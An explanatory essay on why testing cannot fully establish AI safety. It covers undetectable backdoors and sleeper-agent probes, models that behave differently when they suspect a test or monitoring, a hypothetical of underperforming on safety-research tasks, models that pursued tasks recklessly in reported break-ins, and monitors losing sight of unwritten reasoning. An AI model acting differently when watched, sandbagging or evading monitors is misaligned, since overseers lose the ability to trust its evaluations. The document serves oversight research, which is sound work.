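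For some failures, no feasible amount of testing would be enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for backdoors, which are hidden responses that a network gives only to inputs its maker knows how to prepare. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, whoever trains a classifier can add a backdoor that other people cannot find by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. With any realistic amount of computation, they have practically no chance of finding even one input on which the altered network and the original differ. Checking every input would find the backdoor, but the theorem concerns input spaces too large for that. For one restricted type of model, the paper proves a similar result even for testers who have the weights and the training data.

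The theorem means that a test that finds no failures, however large, can't by itself rule out sabotage by the people who trained the network. It applies to failures that somebody planted with great care, and is not evidence that ordinary training produces such failures.

In a later paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study a defender who doesn't have to find the trigger in advance, but only recognise it when it arrives. They assume the attacker's method has to work for a trigger picked at random. An efficient defence exists if the network belongs to a class of functions that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. They also prove, under a stronger cryptographic assumption, that no efficient defence always works for programs in general.

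In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic's researchers studied language models that they had trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared. A simple classifier that read the models' activations could predict almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. The researchers had planted these backdoors by ordinary training and did not try to hide them from such a classifier, so a backdoor designed to escape detection, or one that arose by accident, could be harder to catch.

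### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. A network that can tell tests apart from real work can behave differently in tests without a cryptographic trigger. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

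If suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour, a figure like this leaves only 40 useful cases out of 1,000, those in which the model didn't raise the possibility. Even if it behaved well in all 40, its failure rate when it suspects nothing could be as high as 7.2%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 cases counted. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the 40 without mentioning it.

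Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activations to examine whether models act on a suspicion that they are being tested. cheema (2026) discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much those choices changed the outcome, or in which direction. A rate of 43% could be harmless if the model would have made nearly the same choices anyway.

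Suspecting a test can make a model's results look worse as well as better. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. They probably behaved worse because they believed nothing was at stake. A model that suspects a test might therefore be more careful than usual in one scenario and less careful in another, so evaluators can't apply a single correction to every result.

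Running the same scenario with and without signs of a test can show whether a model behaves differently when tested, but only if the model finds the realistic version convincing. The news site Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that the model's awareness of being tested made Apollo's tests less useful. Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though it writes out less of its reasoning, so its true rate of awareness may be higher still. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI also found cases where models changed their behaviour depending on whether they were monitored.

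A model could also respond to the apparent purpose of a task. Suppose it completes 16% of a set of coding tasks described as capabilities research, but only 10% of the same tasks described as safety research.

A broad test could easily hide this gap. If safety research made up 5% of the tasks, the gap would lower the overall score only from 16% to 15.7%. Testers would have to give the model matched tasks under both descriptions to find it. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would also complicate tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score could mean the model didn't try. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no instances of sandbagging.

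### Building a safety case from many kinds of evidence

Developers rest their claims on more than one test, and increasingly make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised this way. It argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that their known misalignment would do little harm, that severe unknown misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

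The parts of such an argument can make up for each other's weaknesses, so none has to be conclusive if an accident requires several of them to fail at once. Tests may miss a model that behaves well only when watched, but a sandbox limits what that model can do whether or not it believes it is being watched. Monitoring may miss a rare action that a search before release would have provoked. An outside evaluator can look for mistakes that the developer's own tests miss because they rest on the developer's assumptions.

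The report supports its claim about unknown misalignment with four separate arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour, how Anthropic trained the current models, and the results of the alignment assessment. Anthropic considers misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each argument alone, but "very unlikely" on all four taken together.

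Whether that step is justified depends on how far the arguments share the same weaknesses. Suppose we initially put the chance that a model is severely misaligned at 20%, then see three pieces of evidence that are each three times as likely if the model is not severely misaligned. If the evidence is independent, the chance falls to 0.9%. If all three pieces reflect one underlying fact, such as the model's good behaviour whenever it suspects a test, they count only once and the chance falls to 7.7%. Evaluation awareness could affect both the assessment of the current models and the past experience with earlier ones. The report lists evaluation awareness as a limitation, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes and the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

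The report also relies on limits to what the models could do without anyone noticing. This argument can be quite strong for a given model, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its aims, but it has to be made again for every more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk remained low when Mythos 5.2 came out in November, but complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then judges by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz also cites an estimate from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. If developers stated in advance which results would change their conclusion, outsiders could check whether those results had occurred.

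Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. A monitor that reads this reasoning can't check steps the model doesn't write down. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes.

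Developers can reply that they also learn from incidents. After the break-ins, Anthropic widened its search from 141,000 transcripts to 481 million, shared transcripts with METR and published its findings. That is much stronger evidence than a promise that nothing went wrong, but it depends on how well the search worked. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so the search could have missed a kind of misconduct that Claude fails to recognise.

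Anthropic's risk report has a section on redactions, so outsiders may also have to judge its conclusions without seeing all the evidence. In another section, Claude reviews the risk assessment, but this is no substitute for an outside review because the assessment is about Claude models.
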